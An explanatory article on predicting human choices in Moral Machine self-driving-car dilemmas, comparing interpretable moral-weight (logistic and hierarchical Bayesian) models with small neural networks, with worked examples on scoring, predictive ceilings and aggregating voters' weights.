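# Predicting human moral judgements: neural networks and interpretable moral weights

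## What is being predicted, and what are the two ways to predict it?

Psychologists and computer scientists build statistical models that predict what people will choose in a moral dilemma. The models take a dilemma described as a list of numbers and output the probability that a person will pick one option over the other. Much of this work concerns self-driving cars because the Moral Machine, an online experiment about them, collected more moral choices than any other experiment.

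*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the dilemmas shown to visitors to the Moral Machine website. A self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing the road against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

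The public data file encodes the dilemma as two rows of numbers, one for each outcome. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), a later dataset with the same layout, includes a guide to the columns. The main entries are shown below following that guide, with the rows turned into columns. Each column describes the people who would die in that outcome.

| Scenario parameter | Car stays | Car swerves |
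| --- | --- | --- |
| Elderly man | 2 | 0 |
| Elderly woman | 1 | 0 |
| Man | 0 | 1 |
| Woman | 0 | 1 |
| Boy | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the other 15 kinds of character | 0 | 0 |
| Number of characters | 3 | 3 |
| Death requires a swerve (0 no, 1 yes) | 0 | 1 |
| Passengers (0 no, 1 yes) | 0 | 1 |
| Crossing signal (0 none, 1 green, 2 red) | 2 | 0 |

These entries are the scenario parameters. The models predict one more entry, "Saved", which records the respondent's answer as 1 for the group they spared and 0 for the other.

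Researchers encode the same facts in different ways. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, describe what appears to be the same dilemma by listing who survives, and they enter the red light as 3, the number of people crossing on red. The public file uses 2 as a label for red. A model that multiplies and adds would count red as twice green, so it needs the number of people instead, or a separate yes-or-no entry for each colour. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, keep only the dilemmas that set pedestrians against pedestrians and need 42 numbers: twenty character counts for each side, one for the side the car is on and one for the signal. One signal entry is enough because the other side's signal is always the opposite. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building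 Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, use 23 numbers per outcome.

### How the Moral Machine produced its dilemmas

The website opened in June 2016 and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session presented thirteen dilemmas. Each dilemma set two groups of one to five characters against each other, and the visitor had to choose between two outcomes, both certain. The twenty characters are a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a boy, a girl, a homeless person, a large man, a large woman, a criminal, a male and a female executive, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female doctor, a dog and a cat.

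The designers varied nine factors. Six concern the characters: their species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Every session had two dilemmas for each of these six, plus one with characters drawn entirely at random. The other three factors concern the circumstances and varied at random across all the dilemmas: whether a group dies if the car stays on course or if it swerves, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or with no signal.

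The paper's supplement describes how Awad and colleagues built the dilemmas for each factor. For age, they drew pairs of characters of the same sex and put the younger of each pair on one side and the older on the other. The opening dilemma fits this pattern. The boy and the man are each paired with an elderly man, and the woman with the elderly woman, so the two sides match in number and sex. This matching makes the effect of age easy to isolate, but it also means that dilemmas in which, say, the younger side has fewer characters come mostly from the one dilemma in thirteen that is drawn at random.

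The recipes also differ in how many dilemmas they can produce. The age recipe allows 461 distinct line-ups, while the recipe that varies the number of characters allows 1,168,629, and the circumstances multiply each figure by 18. Each recipe supplies two of the thirteen dilemmas in a session, which amounts to roughly six million decisions per recipe. On average, then, each distinct age dilemma drew about 730 answers, while most of the possible number dilemmas drew one or none. Researchers can therefore say with confidence how people divide on a particular age dilemma, but they often have almost no data on a particular number dilemma.

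### Adding up values, or going straight to the choice

One way to predict a choice is with a weights model, which assumes that people attach values to features and estimates those values. Kim and colleagues describe a respondent who saves a female doctor rather than a man. The choice may partly reflect the value this person places on doctors and partly the value they place on women. The modeller lists the features, and a fitting procedure assigns each one a number, its moral weight, so that the weights together reproduce people's choices as closely as possible. For a new dilemma, the model adds up the weights on each side to get that side's utility, then converts the difference between the two utilities into a probability. In the opening dilemma, the weights for being old, being a child, riding in the car and crossing on red would all enter the sum, and a reader could see which of them decided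 the prediction.

A direct network is a neural network that takes the scenario parameters of both options and outputs the probability of a choice. None of its internal parameters has a preassigned meaning, such as the worth of a child. Training adjusts these parameters, often thousands of them, until the outputs fit the choices in the data.

The network can combine features more freely than a plain sum can. Suppose people blamed adults for crossing on red but forgave children. A plain sum applies the same weight for crossing on red to everybody, so the modeller has to think of the exception and add it. A network can learn the exception from the data, if there are enough data. But the modeller no longer has a list of weights that makes it easy to explain the model's predictions.

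### Who wants the predictions

Psychologists want predictions of moral judgements to test how well they understand moral judgement. Laboratory studies usually isolate one principle at a time, such as a reluctance to cause harm by acting. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) point out in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* that such findings often don't show what happens when several principles conflict. They also observe that psychology has tended to favour explanation while machine learning has tended to favour prediction, and they aim to achieve both in one model.

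Designers of machines have a more practical motive. Kim and colleagues present their model as a step towards a self-driving car with human moral values. Awad and colleagues argue that people will not buy such cars, or tolerate them on the roads, unless they find the cars' ethical rules acceptable, so manufacturers and regulators should at least know what the public thinks. Recent work extends beyond cars. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits 24 moral weights for each of 137 countries, then treats the countries as voters choosing among policies. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models 10,000 dilemmas built from the same nine factors and measures how much their preferences differ from people's.

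Correctly predicting what people choose does not show that they choose well. In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed to prohibit any distinction based on personal features, such as age. Moral Machine respondents strongly preferred to spare the young. A model that predicts those respondents well has to use age, and a car that acted on its predictions would break the German rule. Awad and colleagues accept that predicting a preference does not justify it. They write that policymakers need not go along with public opinion, and they state in their supplement, "We do not endorse the valuation of any humans above others". Yet they also call the work of ethicists "useless" if citizens reject the result, a remark that Paulo and colleagues single out. In context, the remark is about whether people will adopt the cars, which is a good reason to find out what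 the public thinks but not evidence that the public is right.

The data are narrow even as a record of opinion, because visitors to the site selected themselves. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to take the results as the final word on what societies prefer. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran studies with a revised format and concluded that the two-option format itself produces the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. If they are right, a model trained on Moral Machine choices could predict those choices very well and still be wrong about what the same people want from self-driving cars.

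### How to score a prediction

A flexible model can memorise the choices it trains on, so researchers test it on held-out data, which are choices they kept out of training. The test measures different things depending on which choices they hold out. Kim and colleagues trained on each respondent's first eight answers and tested on the last five, which checks whether a model can predict more answers from people whose earlier answers it trained on. Agrawal and colleagues split their data by dilemma, using about 80% of the distinct dilemmas for training and the rest for testing. If they had split by individual answer, a popular dilemma would have appeared in both parts, and a model could have scored well on it by memorising how people's answers were divided.

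The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out choices the model predicts correctly, counting the option it rates above 50% as its prediction. Researchers often report AUC as well. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes AUC in terms of patients, as the chance that the model ranks a random person who has the event above a random person who does not. Here the event can be that the respondent saves the left-hand group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

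Accuracy and AUC detect different errors. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two dilemmas, each put to 100 people. In dilemma A, 90 people save the left side, and in dilemma B, 60 do. A model that outputs 0.90 for A and 0.60 for B matches these shares exactly. It predicts "left" both times, so it is correct on 150 of the 200 choices, an accuracy of 75%. Its AUC is 0.70 if ties count as half. Swapping the two outputs leaves the accuracy at 75% but lowers the AUC to 0.30, because the model now ranks the dilemmas in the wrong order. If the model instead outputs 0.99 for A and 0.51 for B, both probabilities are wrong, but the accuracy is still 75% and the AUC is still 0.70.

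Checking calibration can reveal this last fault. When a well-calibrated model gives choices a probability of 70%, about 70% of them turn out that way. Researchers usually plot the predicted probability against the observed share and look for a diagonal line. This can reveal differences between models with similar AUCs. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of deep vein thrombosis, five models had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84, yet one clearly overestimated the risk over part of the range and another underestimated it. Good calibration is not enough on its own either, because a model that predicted the overall average for every dilemma would be well calibrated but useless for distinguishing between dilemmas.

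### The predictive ceiling

The model that predicted exactly what share of people chose each option still got a quarter of the individual choices wrong. No model could have done better, because people facing the same dilemma disagree.

Suppose 100 people face the same dilemma and 70 of them save the passengers. A model that has only the scenario parameters cannot tell the 70 from the 30, because all 100 saw the same scenario. The best it can do is predict "passengers" every time, which is right 70% of the time. Guessing at random in the same proportions would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, states the general rule for people labelling the emotion in a text. The unavoidable error on a case is one minus the share of people who give the most common answer, and the unavoidable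 error for a dataset is the average over its cases. For three equally frequent dilemmas that split 95 to 5, 70 to 30 and 55 to 45, the highest possible accuracy is a little over 73%.

An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know the highest achievable accuracy. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) note that 55% accuracy would be excellent for predicting whether a stock rises or falls from its past returns, but terrible for predicting the motion of the Earth from the masses and positions of the sun and planets. They propose measuring how much of the possible improvement over a naive guess a model achieves. If flipping a coin gives 50% accuracy and the highest achievable accuracy is 70%, a model with 65% accuracy achieves three quarters of the possible improvement.

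The ceiling depends on the model's inputs. If the 70 people in the example were all under forty and the other 30 were all older, a model that also knew each respondent's age could be right every time. The same goes for a model that has learned something about each person from earlier answers. The ceiling also depends on what is being predicted. Inoshita separates predicting a randomly chosen person's answer from predicting the majority's answer, and a model can predict the majority's answer correctly every time on a dilemma that splits 70 to 30.

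The ceiling is hard to estimate from real data. Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table, which records what people did in each distinct case and predicts the best single answer. This works when each case has many answers, but with only a few, chance agreement looks like consensus and the estimated ceiling is too high. If the population splits 70 to 30 on a dilemma and only three people answer it, the larger camp among the three averages 79%. With a single respondent it is always 100%. The age dilemmas in the Moral Machine mostly avoid this problem, but the number dilemmas do not. Agrawal and colleagues also used table lookup to calculate an upper bound for their models. They acknowledge that they scored the table on the same choices they used to fill it, so their bound is probably somewhat too high. For a collection of texts with about 3.4 labels each, Inoshita's estimate of unavoidable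 error ranged from 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method.

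## How are moral weights estimated from people's choices?

To build a weights model, a researcher first decides which features of a dilemma can affect the prediction. The model can have a separate moral weight for each of the Moral Machine's twenty characters, or weights for features that several characters share, such as youth. Someone who spares a girl rather than an elderly woman probably cares about youth, so with shared features, that answer also helps to predict answers about boys.

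The utility of an outcome is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its moral weight. The table shows this calculation for the brake-failure dilemma described earlier. It describes each outcome by its survivors, as Kim and colleagues do, so a positive weight favours saving people with the feature. The weights are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Feature | Invented weight | Car swerves (three elderly pedestrians survive) | Car stays (three passengers survive) |
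| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 1.0 | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 |
| Male | 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Female | 0.2 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Young | 0.6 | 0 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Old | −0.3 | 3 × −0.3 = −0.9 | 0 |
| Crossing on red | −0.2 | 3 × −0.2 = −0.6 | 0 |
| Passenger | −0.1 | 0 | 3 × −0.1 = −0.3 |
| Car swerves | −0.2 | 1 × −0.2 = −0.2 | 0 |
| **Utility** | | **1.5** | **3.5** |

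The logistic function converts the difference between the two utilities into a probability. If U is the utility of swerving minus the utility of staying, then

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

Equal utilities give 50%. Here U is −2.0, so the model predicts that 12% of people would choose to swerve.

The formula also gives each weight an exact meaning. Dividing the probability of swerving by the probability of staying gives the odds, which simplify to e^U. Taking the natural logarithm leaves U itself:

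ln(P / (1 − P)) = U = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each w is the weight of one feature, and each d is the difference between the two outcomes in the count of that feature. If one difference grows by one and the others stay the same, the log-odds change by that feature's weight.

Suppose the elderly pedestrians had crossed where there was no signal. Removing the 0.6 penalty from their side would raise U from −2.0 to −1.4 and the predicted share choosing to swerve from 12% to 20%. In an evenly balanced dilemma, the same 0.6 increase would raise the share from 50% to 65%. The same change in log-odds changes the probability more when the dilemma is more evenly balanced.

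Weights are easily misread as measures of relative worth. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of kidney patient, then used the resulting weights to break ties between ways of matching patients with donors. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) object to this use in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the odds are nine to one, but society doesn't necessarily value the young patient nine times as much, because nearly everyone might favour the young patient only slightly.

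### Where the logistic function comes from

The logistic function can be derived from a random utility model. In this model, a person's utility for each outcome is the weighted sum of its features plus a random amount, and the person picks the outcome with the higher total. The random amount can represent a lapse of attention or relevant features that the model omits. If the two random amounts are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing an outcome is given exactly by the logistic function.

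The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used the formula in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden developed the version in which utility depends on features of the options, and economists have used it widely since.

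Noothigattu and colleagues assume normally distributed randomness instead, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. The two curves have nearly the same shape but different scales. A utility difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the higher-utility option in the logistic model and an 84% chance in the normal model, so weights from the two models are comparable only after rescaling.

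### Fitting the weights

Fitting means finding the weights that would make the observed choices most probable. Suppose 100 people choose between two groups that are identical except that one has an extra "young" feature, and 75 of them save that group. The best-fitting weight for youth gives that group a 75% probability of being saved. This weight is ln(75/25), or about 1.1.

Real dilemmas vary several features at once, so a computer has to search for the best combination of weights. It usually does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum, over all the choices people made, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. A choice that the model gave a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the total, and one it gave 10% adds 2.30. The search is reliable because the total has no local low points above its minimum where the search could get stuck.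 Noothigattu and colleagues show this for their version of the model, and it also holds for the logistic version.

One person's weights are hard to estimate because each person gives very few answers, and only a few of those isolate any given feature of the characters. If all of a respondent's answers fit a preference for the young, a larger weight for youth can always make them more probable, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. Researchers therefore need another source of information to keep the estimates reasonable.

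### Learning about one person from a group

Kim and colleagues get that information from other respondents. Their model starts with a table of zeros and ones, 18 rows by 24 columns, that converts characters into abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts as both female and a doctor. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) simulates respondents using the same decision process and lists 18 features: intervene, male, female, young, old, infancy, pregnancy, large, fit, executive, doctor, homeless, criminal, human, non-human, passenger, legal and illegal. Fourteen describe characters and four describe circumstances. The 24 columns fit the same division, with twenty for characters and four for circumstances.

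The model gives each respondent their own 18 weights and assumes that these come from a normal distribution for the respondent's group, such as a country or culture. The distribution has a mean for each weight, which Kim and colleagues interpret as the group's norm. Its covariance matrix describes how much members differ and how the weights vary together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that places a high value on infancy to place a high value on pregnancy too. If so, an answer about a baby also shifts the estimate of how the respondent values a pregnant woman.

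Bayes' rule combines these assumptions with the choices. The result is the posterior, a probability distribution over everything unknown:

P(individual weights, group mean, covariance | choices) ∝ P(choices | individual weights) × P(individual weights | group mean, covariance) × P(group mean) × P(covariance)

The first factor on the right multiplies the logistic probabilities of all the choices, so it favours weights that fit the answers. The second favours weights typical of the group. The last two are priors, which express what the modeller assumes before seeing any data. Kim and colleagues centre the prior for the group mean on zero, so the model starts with no preference between young and old. For the covariance they use the LKJ distribution with its parameter set to 2, which makes weak correlations between weights more likely than strong ones. Sivill (2019) adds in *Ethical and Statistical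 Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* that the model used a narrow normal prior for how much respondents differ, and that Kim and colleagues reported the single most probable set of values instead of the whole posterior.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the group affects an individual estimate. Suppose one respondent's answers alone give a weight of 2.0 for youth, with a standard error of 1.0. Weights in the group average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined estimate averages the two values in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The respondent's value has a precision of 1 and the group average has a precision of 4, so the estimate is (1 × 2.0 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.8. If the respondent answered many more questions, the standard error would shrink and the estimate would move closer to the value from their answers alone.

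To illustrate the method, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 choices made by 99 randomly sampled respondents from Denmark. They inferred a group mean, a covariance matrix and individual weights, and showed that the weights varied among three of the respondents. The model has more unknowns than there are choices, with 1,782 individual weights, 18 group means and 171 distinct entries in the covariance matrix. It can be fitted only because the group distribution and the priors limit their values. The average weights are probably the most reliable estimates because they draw on everyone's choices. With only 99 people, many of the 153 covariances between pairs of weights must depend heavily on the prior.

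### Does the group help?

Kim and colleagues compared their full model with three simpler ones, using data from 10,000 respondents. They drew groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. As described earlier, they used eight of each person's choices for training and five for testing, so the largest group supplied 1,024 training choices and 640 test choices.

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights | Do other people's answers help? |
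| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark 1 | Each character and circumstance | One set for everyone | Yes, all answers count equally |
| Benchmark 2 | Each abstract feature | One set for everyone | Yes, all answers count equally |
| Benchmark 3 | Each abstract feature | A separate set for each person | No |
| Full model | Each abstract feature | A separate set for each person | Yes, through the group distribution |

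The first two benchmarks differ only in whether they use abstract features, so the gap between them measures the benefit of abstraction. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmark 2 and the full model to letting people differ, and the gap between benchmark 3 and the full model to using information about the group. These two comparisons isolate those effects less well because the full model, unlike either benchmark, also learns which weights are correlated.

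Accuracy improved with group size for the first two benchmarks, and improved consistently for the full model. Benchmark 3 did not improve, as expected, because adding more people provides no information about the people it already has. The full model's improvement is good evidence that other people's answers help to predict an individual's. It isn't evidence about cultures, because Kim and colleagues treated each sample as one group.

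Sivill applied the same approach to a laboratory study in which 201 German participants drove a virtual car and chose which lane to hit. With six features, the hierarchical model predicted 82% of decisions. It did better than both a model without the hierarchy and one that gave every feature equal weight. The approach therefore works outside the Moral Machine, at least for one other driving task.

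But accuracy also changed with the prior. It was highest when Sivill set the LKJ parameter to 1, which removes the preference for weak correlations, and it also improved under a prior that let people differ more from one another. The best result, 85.5%, came from adding participants' ratings of general statements, such as whether protecting oneself should take priority over protecting others. That version's accuracy varied a lot between splits of the data, and it had an advantage because it used more information about each person. Participants also gave the ratings after driving, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. The normal distribution is also an assumption, which Wiedeman and colleagues examine with simulated respondents.

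The choice of features matters too. Sivill applied the method to 224 people's answers to twenty more varied dilemmas, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. Accuracy rose with the number of features up to seven, then fell. With eleven features, the fitting procedure did not converge. The Moral Machine suits this kind of model partly because its designers built the dilemmas from a fixed list of characters, which makes the features fairly easy to choose.

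### Uncertain predictions and slow answers

The Moral Machine also recorded how long people took to answer, so Kim and colleagues could check the model against something it had not been trained to predict. They used 22,451 judgments from 1,727 respondents in the United States and left out answers that took more than two minutes, because people could leave the website and come back. They estimated each respondent's weights from the choices, calculated the probability of swerving in each dilemma, and measured certainty as the distance of that probability from 50%.

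People answered faster, on average, when the model's predictions were more certain. This is what one would expect if the utility difference reflects how hard a dilemma feels, since other experiments on two-way decisions have found that people take longer when the evidence for either option is weak. The result supports the model as a measure of difficulty, but it is weaker evidence that people add up weighted features, because someone using a rule of thumb might also hesitate when the rule doesn't clearly apply.

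Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the weights from response times as well as choices. The logistic model treats quick and slow answers the same, but a quick answer suggests a larger difference in utility between the options. In *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues follow this idea by modelling both choices and reaction times. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence for the two options builds up over time until it reaches a threshold, so a larger difference in utility can produce a faster decision.

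### What the choices cannot determine

Researchers cannot always estimate every weight from the data, however many people respond. The logistic formula uses only the difference between two utilities, so anything that adds equally to both sides cancels out. In the worked example, being human added 3.0 to each side, so changing that weight from 1.0 to 50 would not change the prediction. Researchers can estimate the weight for being human only from dilemmas in which the two sides have different numbers of people.

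Even those dilemmas can't separate features that overlap completely. Suppose every human character is either male or female. In the invented example, a man adds 1.0 to the utility (1.0 for being human and 0 for being male) and a woman adds 1.2. If the weights were instead 0 for human, 1.0 for male and 1.2 for female, the totals would be the same, and so would every prediction. The data can determine that a woman adds 0.2 more than a man, but not how much of her total comes from being human.

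The 18 features that Wiedeman and colleagues list include male, female and human, so this problem arises for the model of Kim and colleagues. The names of three characters, the baby, the homeless person and the criminal, don't specify a sex. If the matrix codes them as neither male nor female, moving weight from "human" to "male" and "female" would lower their totals. Raising the separate weights for infancy, homelessness and criminality by the same amount would restore those totals, provided that "infancy" applies only to the baby. The overlap then involves six weights instead of three, and the data still can't determine the split.

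Noothigattu and colleagues' model uses 23 features, including a count for each of the twenty characters and the total number of characters. These features overlap because the total is the sum of the twenty counts. Raising the total's weight by 1 and lowering all twenty character weights by 1 therefore leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

A prior selects one solution by favouring some weights over others. Suppose the data have fixed the man's total at 1.0 and the woman's at 1.2, and the prior for each weight is an independent normal distribution centred on zero with the same variance. The most probable solution is the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gives about 0.73 to human, 0.27 to male and 0.47 to female. If the prior for human had four times the variance of the other two, the weights would be about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.22. Both sets of weights make identical predictions,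 and in both a woman adds 0.2 more than a man. But a reader might conclude from the first set that people care moderately about humanity and quite a lot about sex, and from the second that humanity is nearly all that matters.

A full posterior would show a wide range of plausible values for each of the overlapping weights, but a single most probable set of weights leaves out this uncertainty. For these features, it is safer to report the total for each character, or the difference between two characters, than the separate weights.

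Weights are hard to compare between people because the logistic model fixes the amount of randomness in advance, so a person's consistency affects the size of their weights. If two people have the same priorities but one answers carelessly, all of that person's weights will tend to be smaller. The ratios between one person's weights can still be informative, but having a larger weight for youth than someone else doesn't necessarily mean caring more about youth.

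### Combining individual weights into one decision

Noothigattu and colleagues designed a method for a self-driving car to make collective decisions using people's moral weights. They used 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 Moral Machine respondents, whom they treated as voters. They estimated each voter's weights separately, then averaged them across voters. The system picks the outcome with the highest utility under the average weights. They averaged the weights in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models. They intend the method only for dilemmas that the car cannot avoid and the law doesn't settle.

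Voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Plurality voting, for example, counts only first choices, while the Borda count awards points for every position in a ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues prove in their main theorem that this disagreement largely disappears if the votes come from a single model of the kind they use. An outcome with the highest average utility then always wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

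The theorem applies to imaginary votes generated from the averaged weights, and the real voters might choose differently. Suppose two voters prefer outcome A by a utility difference of 1, and a third prefers outcome B by a difference of 4. The average utility difference favours B by about 0.67. But under the three voters' individual models, a voter picked at random would choose A about 56% of the time.

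To see how often this kind of conflict arises, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a Borda count over votes sampled from the individual models. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases with two options, and 95.1% of the time with ten options. Averaging therefore loses little information about the fitted models, but the comparison doesn't test whether those models predict what people choose. Both methods use the same estimated weights, so they could agree often even if the estimates for individual voters were poor.

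Many of the estimates were probably poor. Each voter made about 14 choices, and the model has 23 weights, so the best-fitting weights will often be infinite. In a simulation with 20 features and five options per decision, Noothigattu and colleagues found that weights estimated from 30 choices per voter gave the correct winner 74.6% of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 88.2%. They acknowledge that 14 choices may be too few and suggest Kim and colleagues' group distribution as a remedy. They also cite a food-donation project in which many voters made up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices.

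Better estimates would not remove the objection that averaging is unfair to minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population with two groups, each with a single shared set of weights. They examine how often the averaged weights produce the minority's preferred choice when the groups disagree. Under their assumptions, a minority that makes up 30% of the population gets its choice in only about 26% of these cases if the two sets of weights are unrelated (at right angles when pictured as arrows). If the groups' values are strongly opposed, with 150 degrees between the arrows, the figure falls to about 13%.

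The result can get worse if the groups misreport their values. The majority can exaggerate its differences from the minority until the average matches what the majority wanted. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups settle into stable strategies, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, because their answers wouldn't control real cars, but voters in a real system would have more reason to. The model also assumes uniform groups and dilemmas spread evenly in every direction, so the exact percentages wouldn't carry over to real traffic. Feffer and colleagues discuss letting a randomly chosen voter decide each case. The minority would then win its 30% of disputes and nobody would gain by lying, but the choice of whom to save could differ between two identical accidents.

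## How does a network predict a choice with no values written into it?

A weights model can use only the features that a modeller gives it, whereas a direct network starts from the scenario parameters, and training determines how they combine. The network that Agrawal and colleagues trained on Moral Machine choices is small enough to follow step by step. It is a feedforward network, so numbers pass through it in one direction, from the description of the dilemma to a probability.

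### One dilemma, layer by layer

In one of their example dilemmas, an empty car is heading for a girl, an elderly woman and a dog, who are crossing illegally. If the car swerves, it will kill a baby, a woman and a dog, who are crossing legally. Six of the 40 character counts are 1 and the rest are 0. The last two of the 42 inputs give the car's side and the left group's signal. Suppose the girl's group is on the left, and the signal input is 1 for crossing illegally, 0 for no signal and −1 for crossing legally.

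The inputs go to a first hidden layer of 32 units. Each unit multiplies every input by a parameter of its own, then adds up the products and a constant called a bias. If the total is positive, the unit outputs it, and otherwise it outputs 0:

h = max(0, b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₄₂x₄₂)

A second layer of 32 units does the same with the first layer's outputs, and a third layer does the same with the second layer's outputs. A single output unit combines the third layer's outputs into one total. The logistic function converts this total into the probability that a person saves the left group.

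Without the cut-off at zero, the extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. An invented unit in the first layer might have a parameter of 1 for each kind of adult on the left, 5 for the signal, 0 for everything else, and a bias of −5. A group has at most five characters, so this unit outputs the number of adults on the left if they are crossing illegally, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the elderly woman makes the output 1 + 5 − 5 = 1. If her group were crossing legally, the total would be 1 − 5 − 5 = −9 and the output would be 0. Later layers can use this output to lower the chance of saving adults who break the law without lowering it for children. Units in a trained network are rarely this easy to interpret.

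The whole network has 3,521 parameters:

| Layer | Multipliers | Biases | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden layer | 42 × 32 = 1,344 | 32 | 1,376 |
| Second hidden layer | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 32 | 1,056 |
| Third hidden layer | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 32 | 1,056 |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| **Whole network** | **3,424** | **97** | **3,521** |

Agrawal and colleagues compared the network with a model that has 22 weights, one for each character, one for the car's side and one for the signal. They liken the network's last layer to this kind of model, because it also multiplies features by numbers and adds them up. But the earlier layers construct those features during training, and nobody labels them. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, so units in the same position in two trained networks can compute completely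 different features.

### Training on answers that disagree

Training usually starts from random parameters. At each step, the software runs a batch of dilemmas through the network and calculates the cross-entropy loss. It then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Agrawal and colleagues used Adam, a standard procedure that adapts the step size for each parameter.

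Agrawal and colleagues used batches of 8,192 choices for their main comparison and 512 for smaller datasets. They tried various numbers of layers and units, found that most versions performed similarly, and chose three layers of 32 units each. Unlike the logistic model's loss, a network's loss can have local minima, so training may not find the best parameters.

The training data record only individual answers, 1 for saving the left group and 0 for saving the right. The network can still learn what share of people choose each side. Suppose a share q of people save the left group and the network gives that choice a probability of p. The average loss for this dilemma is

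L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope is

dL/dp = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. If 70 out of 100 people save the left group, the average loss is 0.61 when the network predicts 70%, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%, 0.76 for 90% and 1.39 for 99%. Each "left" answer pushes the prediction up and each "right" answer pushes it down, and these effects cancel out at 70%.

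A loss with this property is strictly proper, meaning that the true probability is the only prediction that minimises it (Mey and Loog, 2019, *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*). The loss exceeds its minimum by at least 2(p − q)² (Kotłowski and Dembczyński, 2015, *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*). If a network's average loss on the whole population of choices is within 0.02 of the minimum, the root-mean-square error of its predicted shares is therefore at most 10 percentage points.

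A model can reach the minimum only if it can represent the true shares. If it can't, Mey and Loog explain, minimising the loss yields the closest approximation the model can represent, with closeness measured in a way that depends on the loss. The weights model uses the same loss, so minimising it also pushes the model's predictions towards the true shares, but they will be wrong wherever a plain sum can't produce those shares.

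Reaching the minimum also requires enough answers. When a dilemma has only one recorded answer, the share in the training data is 0% or 100%, and a network that fitted it perfectly would be certain about a dilemma that might divide people evenly. Sharing the same parameters across all dilemmas usually limits this overfitting. Changing them to fit one unusual answer also changes the predictions for many similar dilemmas, making those predictions fit other people's answers less well.

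### Why not train the network to pick the winner?

Hinge loss is a common alternative that trains the network to predict only which side wins. Let y be 1 if a person saves the left group and −1 if they save the right, and let s be the network's score, with positive scores favouring the left. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ys), which is zero when s has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1.

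Suppose again that 70% of people save the left group. For scores between −1 and 1, the average loss is

0.7(1 − s) + 0.3(1 + s) = 1 − 0.4s

The average loss falls until s reaches 1. Beyond that point the "left" answers add no loss but the "right" answers keep adding more, so the best score is 1. If 51% of people save the left group, the average loss is 1 − 0.02s and the best score is still 1, just as it is if 99% do. The best score therefore shows which group the majority saved, but not how large the majority was. For this reason, *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) describes hinge loss as unsuitable for estimating probabilities.

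Accuracy would not reveal the problem. In the earlier example, 90 out of 100 people save the left side in one dilemma and 60 out of 100 do in the other. A network with the ideal hinge scores would score both dilemmas at 1 and achieve 75% accuracy, the highest possible. But its AUC would be 0.50 instead of 0.70, because its scores wouldn't distinguish the 90–10 split from the 60–40 split.

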